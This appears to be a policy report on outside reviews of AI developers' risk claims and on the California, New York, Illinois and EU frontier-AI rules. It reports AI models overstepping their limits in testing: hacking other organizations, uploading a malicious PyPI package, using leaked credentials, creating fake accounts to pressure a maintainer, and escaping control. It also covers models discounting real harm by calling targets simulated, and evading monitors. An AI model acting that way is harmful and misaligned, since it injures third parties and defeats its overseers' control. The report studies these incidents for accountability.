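A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still think the company failed to support it. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

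METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence came from a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to the survey's framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which made the survey results look slightly more reassuring than they were.

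METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. The tests are stronger evidence than the absence of public reports, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

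Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore have given the report too much credit. METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. METR recommended the original to readers because that review assessed the report as METR had first received it. Correcting a report after a review improves it, but the corrected version no longer shows how well the company reasoned without help.

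METR also objected in May that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate research completely. This became the main issue in November, when METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. A useful early warning should come while the risk is still low, so METR's agreement about the risk did not settle whether the models had crossed that threshold.

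METR could raise this doubt because it had seen Anthropic's private figures. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. Even with this access, METR did not reach a single clear answer. Its main estimate was that benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

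### The transcripts Anthropic missed

External review can uncover a problem before the reviewer starts reading. Anthropic found the three cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July 2026 by using AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts.

The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this incident itself, but it might not have done so as soon if it hadn't needed to give METR a complete set of records.

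Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The result is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of how many unknown ones the search would miss. A search with a 30% chance of missing any one incident would still find all four about 24% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like.

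The wider investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. An evaluation partner had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet while telling Claude that it had no internet access. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to operational failures", because the models kept stating in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

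The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to reach a security company's database. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and found that Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concedes that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude had said.

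Anthropic reached this less flattering account on its own, before METR's investigation. Under an initial eight-week agreement, which can be extended, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. With the transcripts, METR can look for other explanations instead of only assessing the one Anthropic gave in its July announcement.

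### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 test incident

A separate incident with Mythos 5 occurred in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between July 25 and 28, 2026, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

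AISI's own set-up made the incident possible. AISI had deliberately connected the tests to the internet, unlike the partner in Anthropic's incidents, and had turned off some of the safeguards. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. AISI has since strengthened its security and monitoring, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

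AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each would look better if the other's work were mostly to blame. Two accounts from parties with opposite incentives are still more useful than one, especially where they agree.

In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks it is in a simulation.

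This fits well with Anthropic's analysis of the PyPI case. The two investigations seem to disagree about newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

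Models that earn better safety scores because training improved them should also behave better in real use, but models that merely recognized the test might not. In its assessment of the four earlier incidents, Anthropic had Mythos 5 repeat a similar task in a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain why biased reasoning has become less common, but it is cautious about the simulated results. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

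### Reviewers who depend on access

The most serious objection to these arrangements is that a company can end them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges rejects Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

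Gyges also points to METR's social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The financial part of the objection is weaker. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it does use significant free access to their models. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so it could keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill. But money could not replace its access to Anthropic's internal records, which only Anthropic can supply.

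Government evaluators also depend on developers for access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that AISI did not get to test the model before its release, the first time it had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI could not require Anthropic to give it access. It had published its incident report about Mythos 5 only weeks earlier, but the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was retaliating. The company had also set new requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards, which may have contributed.

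Defenders of voluntary review can point out that reviewers now disclose their terms, which helps readers allow for some limits more than others. Someone who knows that Jurkovic and colleagues saw only one document won't treat their review as an inspection of the company. A reviewer's reluctance to criticize is harder to allow for. Because METR admitted that it left out some unflattering claims, readers know which way to adjust, but not by how much. In the invented example, they would need to know whether the reviewer approves 20% or 50% of dangerous models.

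External review is more useful when reviewers publish their evidence, because readers can then judge the reviewer as well as the company. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a good investigation from a bad one, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. If the evidence were published, readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult scientific judgments.

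Cotra also doubts that companies' safety claims are precise enough to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as METR did after the break-in at Hugging Face. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the findings about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave readers much less information because of the redactions.

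## Why legal duties leave the limits in place

AI companies can withdraw the access that outside reviewers depend on. A law could remove that choice, but the laws passed so far rely mainly on documents that companies write about themselves. These laws do change a good deal. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking their own promises. But the developers still run the tests, set the thresholds and choose what to redact.

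### What each regime requires

California acted first, with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote New York's RAISE Act in wording close to California's, and the governor has signed the final version, as Pozza, Scott and White confirm in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats much of the same text. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because leading developers will operate in all three states.

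All three cover frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as this report.

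The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and a company can show that it complies by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's *Transparency Chapter* covers documentation for authorities and for companies that build on a model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out a separate chapter on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies may choose another way to comply, and the European Commission could begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

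| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy | A summary of its safety and security framework |
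| What goes only to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Fuller documentation |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | The public version is already a summary |
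| Who checks | The Attorney General can sue | The Attorney General can sue, and a new state office can add rules | An independent auditor, every year | The Commission can request information or access to a model |

These duties would have prevented some of the failures of 2025. xAI would now be breaking the law if it released a frontier model in California with no card or similar report, as it did with Grok 4. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also publish a basic report on matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers.

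The three state laws also cover less than most system cards do. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. None of the three laws requires the separate results for different groups of people that Mitchell and colleagues made central to the original model card.

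### The company still gathers the evidence

California requires a developer to summarize its own assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the developer could comply by saying that none did. The state doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests, and it doesn't specify which tests to run or how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities.

The ban on misleading statements gives the company a reason to be careful, but its good-faith exemption may cover honest ignorance. Anthropic overlooked the missing filters on its contractor platforms when it issued its February 2026 risk rating, but the rating would probably still qualify as sincere. A court might still ask whether the company was reasonable not to check.

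Incident reports could reveal problems that a model card leaves out, but California's SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, meaning death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behavior. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger any duty to disclose under SB 53. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

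Companies must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the state office has to agree to it. These summaries cover the weeks before a model's release, but they will include only the risks that the company has looked for.

Whistleblowers can report what a company has left out. California protects employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of SB 53. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, a high standard that gives the protection some force.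 SB 53's whistleblower section does not mention reports to journalists or outside evaluators, although other California laws may offer some protection.

Illinois will have whistleblower protection too, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law omits both whistleblower protection and outside audits, which earlier drafts had included.

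### What an auditor in Illinois can check

The biggest exception to self-reporting is Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first US law with such a requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

From 2028, each large developer must hire a competent auditor with experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. It must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. These audits could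 expose companies that make detailed promises but neglect them, a problem Stelling and colleagues described.

The audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frameworks and reports, which requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor may therefore need to compare a system card with internal records. But the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the thresholds are sensible or whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

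The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on fees tied to the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has one. Financial auditors face the same problem, and their audits are still useful. The law at least requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information reviewed, which is more than most of the evaluation reports surveyed in *Audit Cards* disclosed.

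Outsiders will see less than the auditor. The company may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and may require the work to take place on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The text gives even state officials access only to a redacted copy. The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because a separate clause exempts any in their possession from public records requests.

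### Redaction with the law's permission

SB 53 lets developers make redactions necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

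These requirements improve on unexplained redactions. A company can't lawfully redact a passage only because it is embarrassing, and it must keep the hidden text long enough for an investigator to ask for it. But no official has to approve a redaction, and California has no routine procedure for comparing the hidden text with the company's explanation. The law also accepts trade secrets as a reason without narrowing it, so readers will still find it hard to tell whether a redaction hides bad news or a useful technique.

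The rule may even favor omission over redaction. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests for catastrophic risk and one gives a worrying but inconclusive result. If the developer includes the result in its report and blacks out the details, it has to explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. If it omits the test from its summary, it has redacted nothing, so the redaction clause doesn't apply. The ban on misleading statements might apply, but somebody would first have to learn that the test existed.

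California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests. Officials will publish anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Few companies are large enough to be covered, so a detailed account could identify one of them, and officials may keep what they publish vague as a result.

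Confidentiality also has benefits, because a company may tell an emergency agency about a weakness that it could not safely describe in public, and officials may be able to act on it. But California may know about an incident that a system card does not mention, and the card's reader has no way to find out.

### The same subjects but different tests

In SB 53, California's legislature said that developers' reporting was not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it. A developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer", but the company chooses the thresholds. The law encourages developers to match the industry's best practices in their reports but does not require it.

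Two companies could therefore comply fully and still give opposite ratings to equally dangerous models. Microsoft could keep using "Critical" for a level of biological risk that OpenAI calls "High". The law also has no equivalent of the STREAM criteria, so a report can summarize a test without giving the number of questions or the scores of human experts.

The state laws differ slightly. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" them. Illinois requires the summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to collect, although a program can't compare two scores if the companies ran different tests. New York's new office can also add reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency, so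 it could require a few common facts about every test without waiting for the legislature.

### Justifying a change without listing it

SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is progress, because a company could previously revise its framework without saying anything, as xAI did. But the law does not define "material" or require a redline, a changelog or a separate explanation of each change. A developer might justify weakening a dozen commitments in one paragraph, and Zhu's study suggests that some of the changes would go unmentioned.

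The 30-day deadline also allows a company to release a model before publishing the rule that applied to it. If a company weakened a safeguard on March 1 and released a model on March 10, it could wait until March 31 to publish the change. A regulator might argue that the old public version still bound the company until then, but SB 53 does not settle the question. The law also doesn't require companies to keep old versions online, and outsiders can't check what changed without them.

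A company can promise more than the law requires. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI commits to recording material changes and their justifications in a changelog within 30 days. Because SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework, California could penalize it for failing to publish that changelog, but could not penalize a competitor that never promised one.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

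The changelog is a small example of a general objection to laws that hold companies to their own words. The objection has four premises:

1. A company can be fined for failing to follow its own framework.
2. The company writes the framework, and the law sets the subjects but not the content.
3. A precise promise is easier to break, and a breach of it is easier to prove, than a vague one.
4. The law has no penalty for vagueness itself.

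If all four are true, a company can reduce its legal risk by writing less precisely.

Both are plainly true for large developers. On the second, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

The third premise requires distinguishing discretionary wording from ambiguous wording. OpenAI's framework states that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI could hardly violate that sentence, because "may" allows it to consult nobody. Ambiguous wording, however, can expose a company to accusations. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together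 with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report published with the model. A discretionary phrase such as "where appropriate" would have been safer for OpenAI, so the law may encourage companies to give themselves discretion more than to write ambiguously.

The fourth premise holds best in California. In New York, a framework that avoids specifics might breach the duty to describe things in detail, and the state office could write rules to enforce that duty.

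A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Let *B* be the value to a company of making a precise promise, for instance in the trust of its customers. Let *F* be the fine, and let *p* and *v* be the chances that the state proves a breach if the promise is precise or vague. Considering only the fine, the company will prefer precision if

$$B > (p - v)\,F$$

Suppose that *p* is 30% and *v* is 5%. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, being precise adds $250,000 to the company's expected fines, or 0.05% of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large. That is a weak reason to be vague, though legal fees and bad publicity would add to it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones,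 before cutting them to $1 million and $3 million. With a $30 million fine, being precise would have added $7.5 million. Raising the fine for broken promises can therefore give companies more reason to be vague, unless the law also requires a certain level of detail.

Defenders of these laws can reply that vague wording is visible to outsiders, who can respond to it. Stelling and colleagues gave companies lower scores for using the word "may". A regulator can ask for more detail, a business customer can choose a supplier that makes firmer promises, and a journalist can write about the difference. This is a good reply where such people are paying attention, but the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had been public for some time, and the median score was still only 18%. Most were written before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the original cause of their vagueness,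 but it could give companies one more reason to leave the wording as it is.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal frameworks separate from their main safety policies, which may also have limited their legal exposure, whether or not they intended it. OpenAI designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and says that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. A firm promise in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce than the same promise in the Frontier Governance Framework. It can still have legal consequences, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever the company makes them.

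### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A dispute over OpenAI's two frameworks shows how these problems combine. The Frontier Governance Framework names four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It also sets out tiers, of which Tier 3 is the most serious.

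In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned the model a tier in any category. At the maximum fine, three violations would cost OpenAI $3 million.

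OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it said "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI had used the same phrase in May when it announced the new framework, which it described as applying relevant parts of that approach to particular regulatory obligations.

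For cybersecurity, the missing tier makes little practical difference. Tier 3 includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, which closely matches OpenAI's description of Astra when it rated the model Critical. A reader could also work out a biological tier, since Tier 2 and the Preparedness Framework's High level both use the same comparison with the tools of 2021.

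The complaint is weakest on harmful manipulation. The framework calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and has no table of tiers for this category, so OpenAI had no tier to assign. SB 53 doesn't list manipulation among its catastrophic risks either.

Midas has a much better case on loss of control. The framework has three tiers for this risk, and Midas points out that the older Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it. The older framework does rate AI self-improvement, but the loss-of-control tiers also depend on whether a model can deceive people and avoid monitoring. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 if it is about as capable as a human expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor is relevant to Tier 2, but it doesn't show that Astra reached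 that tier, because a model can be hard to monitor without being able to evade monitors reliably. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached it.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it did internally. If it assigned tiers and left them out of the cards, it may have failed to summarize the results of its assessments, as SB 53 requires. If it assigned no tiers, it may have failed to follow its framework. But the framework commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which makes the promise hard to enforce and leaves readers unsure what the company promised. The framework also describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, so OpenAI could argue that tiers were not yet practicable.

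No court or state agency appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December 2026. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 again relied on the Preparedness Framework.

The right document to cite for OpenAI's position therefore depends on the purpose. The Frontier Governance Framework sets out what OpenAI has committed to under California law, because it is the company's stated framework for SB 53. The Preparedness Framework and the system cards are better evidence of how OpenAI rates its models and which ratings influence its decisions. The only published tiers for loss of control are in the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI has not publicly applied them to these models. The Preparedness Framework may also change soon, since Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the break-in at Hugging Face.

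### When the state asks for the evidence

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This may be partly because SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines, and the state also wants a court to order changes.

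The complaint treats OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards as evidence against the company. This supports the view that published promises matter, even when they appear in a blog post and the law predates the technology. The complaint also shows that a state can learn about a developer's problems by asking. The Attorney General says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

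Yet the state says it struggled to get more. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports the Attorney General's claim that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, even an official with a subpoena had to work partly from the same material as an ordinary reader.

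### Too weak or too heavy

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general design of SB 53. They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and on public bodies to verify what the companies disclose.

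This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it is less convincing as a description of SB 53 today, because the law relies much more on trust than on verification. California's emergency office reviews incident reports and receives summaries, but the law gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company's records. Singer and colleagues partly concede this. They call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

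Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the 2025 California report that first proposed the approach. After finishing the work, one of the other writers joined the state office that receives companies' reports, and another joined Anthropic. People with this expertise often move between such jobs, but readers may want an assessment from someone with less connection to the system.

Critics who find the duties too weak, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, focus on the lack of systematic checks. Illinois has addressed part of that criticism with its audits. Covering models in training would address another part, and OpenAI has asked for this despite having earlier opposed SB 53.

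It has become harder to argue that the duties are too heavy. Small companies are exempt from most of them, the three states use similar wording, and only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none. Still, each new document takes time from people who could be testing models and gives readers another text to reconcile with the rest. OpenAI now maintains two frameworks, a system card for each model, and a separate report for Europe, and its legal department oversees changes to one of the frameworks.

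A more serious concern is that detailed rules would go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The virology test supports this. If a legislature had required the original multiple-choice format in early 2025, companies might still be reporting a score that showed no difference between o3 and the older o1. This is a strong reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a much weaker reason to let companies leave out how many questions they asked.
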